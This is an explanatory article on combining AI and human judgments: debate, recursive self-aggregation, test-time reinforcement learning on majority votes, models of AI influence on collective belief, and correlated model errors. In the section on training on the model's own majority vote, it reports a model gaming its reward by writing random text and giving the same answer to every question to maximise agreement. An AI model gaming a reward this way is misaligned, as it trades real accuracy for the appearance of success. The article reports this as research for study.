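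The researchers also trained agents to state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 10 and to consider the confidence of others. Training rewarded agents for right answers, and for stating high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones. In the counting model above, this gives confident answers more weight. Suppose three of the five agents are right and state an average confidence of 8, while the two wrong ones state 6. If each answer adds a tenth of its stated confidence to the counts, the counts rise from 3 and 2 to 5.4 and 3.2, and belief in the right answer rises from 60% to 63%. Zhu and colleagues prove that this weighting raises expected belief in the right answer whenever confidence tends to be higher for right answers.

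Averages over their six benchmarks show modest improvements on a plain vote:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Vote without debate | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Debate with diverse starting answers | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Debate with confidence training | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Debate with both | 76.0% | 70.8% |

The new methods had some advantage in this comparison. Diverse debates began with ten samples, while the vote used five, and confidence training gave agents extra practice on the kinds of questions in four of the six benchmarks. But the trained agents also beat the vote on the two benchmarks they hadn't trained on. Agents trained to combine answers without stating confidence did less well, averaging 74.0% for Qwen and 70.0% for Llama when they started from diverse answers.

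Choi and colleagues had tried a simpler fix, in which agents kept their answer if it matched the majority's. This raised Qwen's accuracy after two rounds of debate to about 76%, but a plain vote without debate had reached 77%.

### One model combining its own answers

A vote can't select a right answer that only a few samples contain, and *ODSA* (2026) notes that models often produce a correct answer that the selection step then misses. One alternative is to have the model read several of its own solutions and write a new one. It can then take a correct step from a solution whose final answer is wrong. Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, turned this into a repeated procedure:

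1. The model solves the problem several times separately, for example 16 times.
2. For each of 16 new solutions, a program picks four of the existing ones at random, and the model reads them and writes an improved version.
3. The new solutions replace the old ones, and the model repeats the second step.
4. At the end, the program picks one of the 16 solutions at random or takes a majority vote.

With these numbers, Google's Gemini 3 Flash improved from 37.8% to 59.3% after ten steps on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. The researchers picked the final solution at random, so the improvement didn't come from a final vote. The higher score took about 160 solutions, compared with one for the ordinary score. On other benchmarks, the much smaller Qwen3-4B also did better with this method than with methods that only sample separate answers or only revise a single one.

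A solution that would lose a vote can still spread. If only one of the 16 solutions is right, the model will read it while writing four of the next 16, on average, and there is a 99% chance that it will be read at least once. If the model simply copied one of the four solutions it had read, chosen at random, the expected number of right solutions would stay at one, as in the martingale. If the model recognised and used the right solution half of the times it read it, there would be two on average after one step and nearly four after the next. The method therefore depends on the model being better at recognising a good solution than at finding one.

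Showing the model only four solutions at a time slows the loss of diversity. Venkatraman and colleagues still expect the solutions to become more alike with each step, as common patterns of reasoning spread. They warn that good solutions take longer to spread in a very large pool.

Faulty behavior can spread in the same way. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B used this method to write computer programs. Its accuracy improved from round to round, but its final accuracy was six percentage points lower with a pool of 128 solutions than with a pool of 8, even though the larger pool took about 16 times as much computation. Instead of writing a complete program, the model occasionally tried to run a test with a tool it didn't have. It imitated these failed attempts in later rounds, and they became more common. Scoring the solutions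 after each round and passing on only the better half limited the problem and made larger pools more useful.

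## Training a model on its own majority vote

A vote or a debate combines a model's answers without changing the model. Developers can also train the model to give the majority answer more often. Each later vote then combines answers from a model trained on the results of earlier votes.

### The training loop

The best-known version is test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *TTRL*. It trains a model on the very questions that someone wants answered, without an answer key. In the main experiments it works as follows:

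1. The model answers the same question 64 times separately, as in self-consistency.
2. A program takes the most frequent answer as the pseudo-label, an answer that training treats as correct although nobody has checked it.
3. The program keeps 32 of the responses and gives a reward of 1 to those that match the pseudo-label and 0 to the rest.
4. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the rewarded responses more likely and the others less likely.
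5. The updated model answers again, and the program takes a new vote.

The researchers went through each set of questions between 10 and 80 times, with the most repetitions for the smallest set.

### Two questions with the shares reversed

Suppose a model answers one question correctly in 50% of its samples, gives a particular wrong answer in 40%, and gives various other answers in 10%. On a second question, it gives a particular wrong answer in 50% of its samples and the right answer in 40%. Suppose also that each round of training raises the odds of the most common answer against every other answer by a quarter.

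| Rounds of training | Right answer's share, first question | Right answer's share, second question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% |
| 1 | 56% | 36% |
| 5 | 75% | 20% |
| 10 | 90% | 8% |
| 20 | 99% | 1% |

The reward depends only on which answer is most common, so training drives the model towards the right answer on the first question and the wrong answer on the second. Averaged over both questions, the chance that a single answer is right rises from 45% to 50%. A large majority vote is right on one of the two questions both before and after training.

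The same holds for any number of questions if the model learns each one separately and the votes are large. On each question, the model settles on the answer that was most common before training, so its single answers become as accurate as the untrained model's majority vote. Training would remove the need to vote, but it could not make the model more accurate than that vote.

Real votes are noisier, so with 64 samples, an answer that leads by 50% to 40% wins the first vote only about 80% of the time, and a few chance results can put the runner-up ahead permanently. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) showed that when two answers start close together, the probability that the runner-up wins is the probability that a normally distributed error exceeds the starting gap. In one of their examples, with eight samples per vote, that probability is 30%. By their formula,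 making each update a quarter as large would cut it to about 15%, because more votes would count before the outcome was settled. Smaller updates therefore help when the leading answer is right, but they also make a wrong answer more likely to win if it starts in the lead.

The answers also share the model's parameters. When training lowers the probability of a third answer, it can also lower that of whichever of the two leading answers is more closely tied to it, so the answer that leads at the start can be the more likely of the two to lose. Hwang and colleagues trained three models on multiple-choice questions and counted a question as decided once one answer reached a probability of 95%. In the sets that they kept training for 300 steps, the leading answer did not change afterwards on any of the 1,792 decided questions.

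Early luck also determines the outcome of an urn cascade, but each player still draws an informative ball, so a little public evidence can restart learning. A model that has settled on one answer almost never produces the others, so later votes add almost no new information.

### How other questions help

Zuo and colleagues found that models trained this way became more accurate than their original majority vote. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority vote from 66.4% to 85.2%, and the trained model's single answers were more accurate than the untrained model's vote. The model could not have improved on its original vote this much if it had learned each question separately.

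Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, attribute this to how training combines questions. Each update sums the adjustments from a batch of questions and applies the total to one set of parameters. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, and the other questions accounted for the rest.

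Wrong labels do little harm if they push in unrelated directions. Suppose 60 of the 100 questions in a batch have the right label, and each pushes the parameters one unit in the same useful direction. The other 40 have wrong labels, and each pushes one unit in its own unrelated direction. The right labels add up to 60 units, while the wrong ones mostly cancel and add up to about √40, or 6.3. If the wrong labels all pushed the same way, they would add up to 40. The accuracy of an average of people's estimates likewise depends on whether their errors are independent or shared.

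The measurements fit this account. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, yet the update raised the expected share of right answers on 82% of them. Wilson and colleagues also deliberately corrupted true labels. Flipping up to 30% of the rewards at random preserved the direction of the update, but flipping the same fraction by a rule that favoured short responses destroyed it.

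The match with true labels holds for one update at a time. Over a full run, training on true labels produced a better majority vote on new questions, while training on majority labels mainly made single answers more consistent. Wilson and colleagues expect majority labels to fail when a model makes the same mistake on many questions, or when it trains on the same questions repeatedly until its errors build up. Repeated training on the same questions is a common use of the method. Zuo and colleagues, for example, went through AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, 80 times.

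### Gains, and what they consist of

Most results so far are large gains for small open models. The table shows some of the accuracies Zuo and colleagues report before and after training. GPQA is the set of difficult science questions from the previous section.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
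| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.8% → 0% | 40.8% → 51.0% | – |

*CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) tested majority-vote training more broadly, on 42 pairings of seven models with various benchmarks. The training raised accuracy by an average of 20.4 percentage points over the untrained models, but lowered it in a few pairings. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on GPQA fell from 23.5% to 21.2%.

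Some of the gain probably came from something other than better mathematics. The untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 26% on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels and 36% on the middle one, which is odd if the scores reflect only mathematical ability. Its responses to the easiest problems were also nearly four times as long as they were after training. The model may have partly learned to stop and state an answer, which would also help explain how it beat the untrained model's majority vote.

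An average can also hide questions on which a model gets worse. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual questions as three models trained. They classed 0.7% of the questions as newly learned and 21.6% as degraded. Degradation was concentrated in the weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B, at 53.8% of MATH-500 questions, compared with 0.8% for Qwen3-4B.

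The Llama model must still have answered some degraded questions correctly part of the time, although Lin and colleagues describe these questions as having gone from correct to incorrect. They report that its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, but it could have scored at most 46.2% if it had got every degraded question wrong.

Early in training, the right answer received about 58% of the votes on the MATH-500 questions that this model ended up getting wrong or doing worse on. By the last third of training, it received almost none. Some decline is expected because the researchers picked these questions based on the model's final results. But the high starting figure shows that the model often stopped giving right answers it had been able to find earlier.

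### Why rewarded agreement loses its meaning

Before training, agreement among a model's samples is evidence that an answer is right. But training rewards the agreement itself, and a model can produce agreement without any reasoning. If it answered "12" to every question, all its samples would match the majority and receive the full reward of 1. A model whose majority answer was always right, but which gave that answer in only 60% of its samples, would average 0.6.

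Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, observed a model drift to this extreme. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three collections of mathematics problems and tested it on other problems. At its best, majority-vote training on each collection roughly doubled the model's accuracy, and on two of them it matched training with true answers.

On the third, a harder collection of 17,398 problems called DAPO, accuracy at first rose as fast as it did with true answers. It peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed just as the reward from agreement jumped. The model had begun to write what looked like random text, followed by nearly the same final answer to every question. Under the effective-number formula, any number of samples that always agree counts as one judgment.

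The same model did not collapse when it trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. It settled on one answer to each problem, and its accuracy stayed high. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that training on a small set stops by itself because once all the samples agree, they get the same reward and the update no longer favours any of them over the others. A large set keeps supplying questions on which the samples disagree, so the model can still gain reward by giving the same answer to every question.

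Agreement can also rise faster than accuracy without a collapse. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on its own majority answers to AIME 2024. The share of samples that gave the majority answer rose much faster than in training with true answers, and accuracy levelled off once that share neared its limit. The model finished at 22% accuracy, compared with 63% for a model trained on the true answers. That gap overstates the benefit of better labels, because the model trained on true answers had been trained on the answers to its own test.

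### Accurate rewards from wrong labels

A wrong pseudo-label can still produce mostly correct rewards. Suppose 11 of 64 samples share a wrong answer, 4 give the right one, and the other 49 give different wrong answers. The vote picks the shared wrong answer as the label, which wrongly rewards those 11 samples and denies a reward to the 4 correct ones. The other 49 correctly get a reward of zero, so 77% of the rewards are accurate.

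Zuo and colleagues call a correct reward from a wrong pseudo-label a "lucky hit" and count it among the reasons the method works. Early in the training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, only 37% of the pseudo-labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were.

However, reward accuracy is a poor guide to what the model learns. In the example, a program that never rewarded anything would be 94% accurate and teach the model nothing. Training moves the model towards the rewarded samples, and all 11 of those are wrong. *TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) audited a training run on MATH-500 in which reward accuracy stayed near 94%. By the end, 82% of the remaining errors were rewards for wrong answers.

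A majority answer is least trustworthy when it wins narrowly among scattered answers, yet that is when the usual training rule gives each matching sample the strongest push. The rule subtracts the question's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *What If Consensus Lies?* that if a fraction f of the samples match the pseudo-label, each of them gets a weight of √((1 − f)/f). This weight is 2.2 when 17% match and 0.33 when 90% do.

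When the majority answer is wrong, only samples that give a different wrong answer get the correct reward, which is none. These samples disappear as the wrong answers converge. In an example from Shen and colleagues, 18 of 32 samples share a wrong answer, 10 are right, and 4 give other wrong answers. Only those last 4 get the correct reward, so reward accuracy is 12.5%.

### Repairs that reweigh the model's own samples

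Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two kinds of labelling error. Either the model's most likely answer is right but loses a particular vote by chance, or the most likely answer is itself wrong. As in any vote, taking more samples corrects only the first kind. The two can look identical without outside evidence, so methods that use only the model's samples have to rely on indirect signs to tell them apart.

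One sign is the size of the lead. Yan and colleagues reward the leading answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the samples and leads by more than 12.5 percentage points. They also penalise answers that are both rare and uncertain. In the worked questions the lead is 10 points, so neither leading answer would be rewarded. This prevents the harm on the second question but also the improvement on the first. In the 18-to-10 example, the wrong answer meets both conditions, so it would still be rewarded.

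The stricter rule helped most where ordinary majority-vote training failed. On Minerva, a set of science problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B peaked at 14.5% with ordinary training and then got worse, but it reached 41.6% with the stricter rule. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B scored slightly lower with the stricter rule (29.5% instead of 31.6%) because its answers were so scattered that few earned any reward.

Lin and colleagues track how often the majority answer changes from one step to the next. While it keeps changing, they shrink the rewards and give a small reward to any other answer that appears in at least a quarter of the samples. Once the majority answer to a contested question has settled, they skip many of the updates on that question. This raised the Llama model's average over four benchmarks from 24.1% to 29.2%.

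CoRE uses the reasoning as well as the answers. It gives more weight to a group of samples if their solutions resemble one another and if the model assigned high probability to the words it wrote. If the right answer has 8 samples and a wrong one has 24, similarity alone would favor the right answer only if its solutions were 23/7, or about 3.3, times as alike as the wrong ones. Confidence can lower that ratio below 1, so the right answer can win even if its solutions are less alike than the wrong ones.

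For the three mathematics models that Mehrish and Vascon tested, majority voting gained 19.9 points on average, similarity alone 19.8, confidence alone 20.4, and similarity and confidence together 21.6. Over all 42 pairings, CoRE gained 21.7 points, 1.3 more than voting. CoRE is weak when a model is confident in its mistakes, and training on a wrong label makes such confidence more likely because it raises the probability of the responses that led to the label.

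Another repair is to keep the labels fixed, which Shafayat and colleagues did by taking all the votes with the untrained model. Training became much more stable, and the model did about as well as with fresh votes. This casts some doubt on Zuo and colleagues' idea that the method works because the labels improve along with the model. Like a blind forecast, a fixed label is made before the model's votes start to influence it, but if the first vote was wrong, the label stays wrong. Training only on the one-third of problems where the votes agreed most also delayed the collapse.

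### Repairs that check the answer

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that rewards become easier to exploit as they depend less on independent evidence. Two of the repairs restore some of that evidence.

In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) have a language model turn each solution into a short program and run it. If the program's result matches the solution's answer, that answer gets extra votes. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.8% with plain voting to 20.8% with this method. On MATH-500, the method added 0.2 points for the easiest problems and 2 points for the hardest. Running code reliably exposes arithmetic errors, but if the model misreads the question in its solution, the program may repeat the misreading and confirm the wrong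 answer.

Shen and colleagues train a separate checker on other questions whose answers are known. It checks the leading answer and, if it rejects that, the runner-up. If it accepts neither, no answer gets a reward. Accuracy was higher than with plain voting in all nine of their comparisons. The known answers mattered, since in one test training on them cut the share of wrong answers the checker accepted from 52% to 18%.

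The table applies the repairs to the case in which 18 samples share a wrong answer and 10 are right.

| Repair | Outside information | Answer that gets the reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain vote) | None | The wrong one |
| Reward only clear leads | None | The wrong one |
| Weigh similarity and confidence | None | The right one, if its solutions are alike and confident enough |
| Triple the votes of answers that pass a code check | Results of running code | The right one, if at least five of its samples pass and no wrong ones do |
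| Use a trained checker | Answers to other questions | The right one, if the checker rejects the leader and accepts the runner-up |

Average scores do not yet show that outside information works better. The code check added between 1.5 and 2.9 points to plain voting, depending on the model, while the method of Lin and colleagues added between 2.1 and 5.1 without outside information. But the studies start from different baselines. For Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500, Zuo and colleagues reached 61.6% with plain majority-vote training. Lin and colleagues got 52.1% with the same training and 57.3% with their own method.

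## People who consult an AI trained on people's beliefs

A model that trains on its own majority vote learns from its own answers. In a larger feedback loop, people consult chatbots and write down what they now believe, and developers train later chatbots on that writing. Economists have modelled this loop by adding an AI to an older theory of how people influence one another.

### Repeated averaging

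In statistician Morris DeGroot's 1974 model, everyone starts with an estimate of some quantity. In each round, people replace their estimate with a weighted average of the estimates of those they trust, who can include themselves. The weights never change. If everyone can influence everyone else, at least indirectly, the estimates normally converge to a consensus.

The consensus is a weighted average of the starting estimates, and a person's weight measures their influence. People have influence if influential people trust them. *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (Golub, 2025) points out that a person doesn't need many connections to be influential, since a single link from a central person can be enough.

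Suppose a group has one commentator and 1,000 listeners. Each listener gives half the weight to their own estimate and half to the commentator's. The commentator gives half the weight to her own estimate and spreads the rest evenly over the listeners. Her starting estimate then makes up half of the final consensus, and each listener's makes up 0.05%. If everyone's starting errors are independent and equally large, the consensus is about as accurate as the average of four people's starting estimates, and adding a million listeners would hardly change that.

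Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, showed that if starting estimates are independent and right on average, such a group's consensus approaches the truth as the group grows if and only if the influence of its most influential person shrinks to zero. The commentator's influence stays at one half, so her group's consensus does not approach the truth. If all attention is mutual and people weigh their contacts equally, this happens only when one person keeps a fixed share of all the links however large the group becomes.

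People who average in this way count the same information many times, like the players in the urn game who treated every guess as independent evidence. Golub and Jackson show that this does no lasting harm in a large group as long as the repetition doesn't favour a few people too much. They also found that how quickly a group agrees doesn't indicate how accurate it is. For example, a group agrees after one round whether its members all listen to the same person or weigh everyone equally.

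### Adding an AI

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, add an AI that summarises what people believe. It starts by reading everyone's starting beliefs, while people average among themselves once without it. After that, two things happen in every round:

person's next belief = (1 − b) × average of those they trust + b × AI's current output

AI's next output = ρ × its current output + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of people's beliefs

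The training weights are the weights the AI gives to different people's beliefs. They may be unequal because some groups write more online, or because developers adjust the data. The reliance b is the weight a person gives to the AI, and it can differ between people. The persistence ρ is the weight the AI gives to its own previous output. The AI changes slowly when ρ is near 1 and follows current beliefs closely when ρ is near 0.

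The learning gap is the distance between the final consensus and the plain average of everyone's starting beliefs. That average is the best possible estimate because everyone in the model has equally good information. The AI improves learning if the gap is smaller with it than without it.

### The AI's first reading

If everyone relies on the AI equally, a short calculation gives the weight w that its first reading has in the final consensus. In each round, people take a fraction b of their beliefs from the AI, and the AI takes a fraction 1 − ρ of its output from them. The final weights have to balance these two flows, so (1 − ρ)w = b(1 − w), which gives

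w = b / (1 − ρ + b)

Acemoglu and colleagues prove a general formula that gives the same result when reliance is equal. With a reliance of 0.2, the first reading gets 18% of the weight when persistence is 0.1, 67% when it is 0.9 and 95% when it is 0.99.

The AI takes its first reading of people's beliefs before it has influenced anyone, but every later reading partly measures its effect on them. An AI that updates slowly keeps repeating the first reading while people move towards it, so it preserves a record of their beliefs from before the feedback began, much as a blind forecast does. If the training weights are equal, that record is the plain average of the starting beliefs, which is the best possible answer. But if the AI gave most of its weight to one group, slow updating also preserves that mistake.

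Acemoglu and colleagues study this with two groups, a majority and a minority, whose members connect more often within their group than across it. They call the ratio of the two connection rates homophily. Suppose the majority is two thirds of the population and homophily is 10. The majority's starting beliefs should get 67% of the weight in the consensus, but without an AI they get 78%, because its members mostly hear one another. The table shows the weights from the same formula with an AI and a reliance of 0.2.

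| Majority's share of the training weights | Persistence 0.1 | Persistence 0.9 | Persistence 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% (its share of the population) | 72% | 69% | 67% |
| 90% | 84% | 88% | 90% |
| 50% | 63% | 55% | 51% |

Each figure lies between the 78% that the majority gets without an AI and the majority's share of the training weights. Higher persistence moves the figure towards that share. In the top row, slow updating removes almost all of the learning gap. In the bottom row, an AI that updates quickly improves learning by offsetting some of the majority's advantage, but one that updates slowly overcorrects and makes learning worse than it is without an AI.

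### A threshold for the speed of updating

In this example, an AI that weights the groups by their size improves learning at any speed. This no longer holds when the groups rely on the AI to different degrees, because people who rely on it less keep more influence. Suppose the training weights still match the population, but the majority has a reliance of 0.1 and the minority 0.5. The majority then ends up with 81% of the weight if persistence is 0.1, which is more than it has without the AI, and 68% if persistence is 0.99.

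Developers rarely know exactly who relies on their AI or how segregated people's contacts are (homophily). Acemoglu and colleagues therefore ask whether any training weights improve learning for every combination of the two groups' reliance on the AI and across a whole range of homophily. Their main theorem is that a range of weights does so if persistence is above a threshold, but essentially none do if it is below. They prove this for ranges of homophily that begin above twice the ratio of majority to minority and extend beyond 20 times that ratio.

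The threshold can be very high. The paper's formulas put it at about 0.984 when the majority is twice the size of the minority and homophily is from 5 to 50, so the AI must close less than 2% of the gap between its answer and people's current beliefs in each round. The test is this strict because it includes cases in which one group almost ignores the AI while the other almost copies it. A developer who could rule out such extremes could update the AI faster. If the developer knew the homophily and each group's reliance on the AI exactly, some training weights would improve learning at any update speed.

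### Favouring the majority or the minority

When both groups rely on the AI equally, giving the majority more than a certain share of the training weight always does harm. For a majority π times as large as the minority, that share is π²/(π² + 1), or 80% in the two-to-one example. This is also the most influence the majority could have without an AI, however segregated the groups were. An AI that gives the majority more influence always adds to its advantage, and the learning gap grows as the groups become more segregated.

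Favouring the minority helps only at intermediate levels of segregation, and only if reliance on the AI is low enough. In one example, the minority gets 60% of the training weight, reliance is 0.05, persistence is 0.5, and the majority's proper share of the consensus is again 67%.

| Homophily | Majority's weight without AI | Majority's weight with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (fully mixed) | 67% | 64% |
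| 10 | 78% | 69% |
| 200 | 80% | 47% |

The majority has no unfair advantage to correct when the groups are fully mixed. If the groups are almost separate, they hear about each other mainly through the AI, so the training weights determine most of the consensus even when people rely on the AI only a little.

### One AI or several local ones

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare a single global AI with two local ones. In this comparison there are two topics, and each group has information about only one. People who know nothing about a topic start with a belief of zero, and others average these zeros into their own beliefs as if they were information. Each local AI covers one topic, is trained only on the beliefs of the group that knows about it, and influences that group more than the other.

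In this setting, local AIs bring the consensus closer to the truth on both topics than having no AI does. Replacing them with a global AI makes the consensus less accurate on at least one topic, because a global AI uses the same training weights on both. If the majority's beliefs get 78% of the weight, the consensus reaches 78% of the right value on the majority's topic and 22% on the minority's. Changing the weights can only move accuracy from one topic to the other, since the two figures always add up to 100%. With two local AIs, a persistence of 0.5, and a reliance of 0.3 in the informed group and 0.2 in the other, the two figures would be 92% and 72%.

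The local AIs' advantage comes from using the right sources for each topic. A single AI that used only the majority's beliefs on one topic and only the minority's on the other would do exactly as well as the two local ones, if people relied on it in the same way. The theorem is therefore a weak argument against a large AI that can tell which sources are informed about a question.

### What the model leaves out

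The model's most important omission is new evidence. Everyone in it gets all their private information at the start, so an AI loses nothing by keeping its first reading. In reality, facts change and people make discoveries. At a persistence of 0.984, even if everyone adopted a new belief at once and kept it, the AI would need about 43 rounds to move halfway towards it. The threshold theorem includes the benefit of slow updating but not the harm from this delay, so developers can't use it to decide how often to retrain.

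People in the model also never change how much they trust the AI or one another, even if the AI misleads them. A related model, *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026), allows for people who verify what the AI tells them, which reduces how much of its distortion reaches society. The AI in Acemoglu and colleagues' model is only a running average of beliefs, so it can't read a document, check a calculation or notice that two people are repeating the same rumour.

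The model assumes that people's starting errors are independent and cancel out in a large population. If most people shared a misconception, even the best possible training weights would reproduce it. The model also has only one global AI, whereas real users can compare several, which would help if different AIs made different mistakes.

### Do different AIs make the same mistakes?

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The pairwise correlations between their errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, an average of 0.77. By the effective-number formula, the three models together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, though Spiro gives 1.3. Some of the models' training data may have included the outcomes, but leaving out the questions where this seemed likely raised the average correlation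 only to 0.78.

The correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors means that averaging the models removes little of their squared error, but it can't separate shared mistakes from events that nobody could have predicted. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"), so the same outcome enters every model's error. If two forecasters picked their probabilities at random, each anywhere from 0 to 100%, on questions where "yes" and "no" were equally common, their errors would have a correlation of 0.75 even though they shared no beliefs. A better sign of a shared mistake is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

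Other comparisons find that models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same provider or with the same architecture had more strongly correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions and the best single model on 91%, although on 98% of questions at least one model was right.

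Newer models seem to have the same problem. Aitchison and colleagues compared forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions and found that Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave similar probabilities. They then looked for the best combination of five forecasts. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points on a scale where perfect forecasts score 100, because the other could replace it. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered it by about 1.7 points because its forecasts differed more from the rest, although it was only the third most accurate model on its own. The models worked from research that a program had collected in advance, which may account for some of the similarity.

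### Errors from shared training

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 questions that call for rough numerical estimates. Although the models had not communicated, averaging 30 answers from one model typically reduced the error by only 1.7%. The reduction would have been at least 74% if the errors on each question had been independent and centred on the truth. Thirty answers from the same model were equivalent to 1.1 independent answers, and thirty from different models were equivalent to 1.65.

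All the models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but this pattern explained only about a sixth of the error shared by a model's answers to a question. With the pattern removed, different models' average errors on the same question still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69. Three rounds of debate reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93% but left the shared error almost unchanged.

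Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, found the same problem among AI traders. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B took turns trading on which of two answers to a question was true, and each could see the current price. The honest traders' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten of them provided about as much information as 1.4 independent traders. Markets with 5, 10, 20 and 40 traders were all about as accurate as one agent answering alone.

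When copies of the Llama model answered separately, without seeing a price, their errors had a correlation of 0.59. This was most of the correlation found among traders who could see a price, though herding might account for the rest. Across four model families, the average correlation was 0.68 for copies of the same model and 0.40 for models from different families. All these figures may be inflated because the questions come from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The questions also have known answers, so the results may not carry over to forecasts of future events.

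Begin and colleagues traced part of the correlation to preference optimization, a stage of training that makes a model more likely to give the kind of response raters prefer. For the open model Tulu 3, this stage raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter version. It also raised the larger model's accuracy from 68% to 78%, so a developer wouldn't want to skip it just to make the copies disagree.

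The cause of the correlation between different models is less certain. The models learn from much of the same public text, which would give them the same gaps and misconceptions. But Fortuna and Bertalanič say their results don't identify the cause, since misleading questions or errors in the answer key could also make models err together. They flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly having a wrong answer in the key, and removing these changed the models' shared error by only about 5%.

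Hiding the group's average doesn't remove errors from shared training or any other shared source. Suppose 100 people make forecasts without seeing one another's, each with an independent error of variance 1. Before answering, each consults the same AI, whose error is independent of theirs and also has a variance of 1, and gives its answer 30% of the weight. Each person's error variance falls from 1 to 0.58. But the variance of the group's average rises from 0.01 to about 0.095, which makes it about as accurate as the average of 10.5 people who had not consulted the AI. If the 100 people split evenly among three AIs whose errors have a correlation of 0.77, that number rises to about 12.3.

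### Has AI bias reached human forecasters?

Spiro also tested whether Metaculus forecasters had begun to adopt the models' errors. For 179 questions that were open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, he compared the crowd's last forecast before that month with its first forecast after 1 February 2023. If people were copying AI, the crowd should have moved towards the models' forecasts.

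The crowd did move towards the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20. But both the crowd and the models tended to favour the actual outcome, so the crowd could have moved towards the models by learning more. After allowing for the outcome, the crowd had moved only 2.3% of the way to the models' forecasts. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7% to 7.3%, so the result is consistent with no influence and with a modest one. If the true influence were 2.3%, a test of this size would detect it only 23% of the time.

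The dates are a more basic limitation, because they prevent the test from showing how much forecasters rely on AI now. The later forecasts came about two months after ChatGPT's launch, when few people regularly consulted it. Spiro collected the AI forecasts in 2025 from models that nobody could have used in early 2023. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, and their forecasts on the full set of questions were much more accurate than the models' (a Brier score of 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best model). Because the Community Prediction is a median, a few people who copied an AI might not have moved it.

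Spiro also compared how much people and models overestimated the chance of events in five subject areas. For questions from before ChatGPT, their overestimates had a correlation of 0.87. In technology, for example, both overestimated the chance of "yes" by 25 percentage points. Spiro suggests that the models had learned human biases from human writing. If so, shared mistakes aren't enough to show that people got them from AI. The correlation fell to −0.28 for later questions, but with five subject areas and only about 60 of these questions, the change could easily be due to chance.

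Spiro estimates that it would take about 500 questions to detect an influence as small as the one he measured. He also proposes randomly giving some forecasters access to an AI, which would separate its influence from that of news that reaches everyone.

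## Ways of collecting judgments that keep private information in the aggregate

Whoever runs a forecasting site, a committee or a group of AI agents decides what members see before they answer, what they must report, what they earn and how to combine their answers. Each choice affects how much private information reaches the aggregate, and most ways of preserving that information have a drawback for someone.

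### Committing to an answer before seeing the others

The simplest design records each member's answer before showing them the aggregate, which is how Estimize's blind platform and the Delphi method both start. The member can then revise, and the organiser stores both answers. Members can therefore copy the aggregate only in their revised answers.

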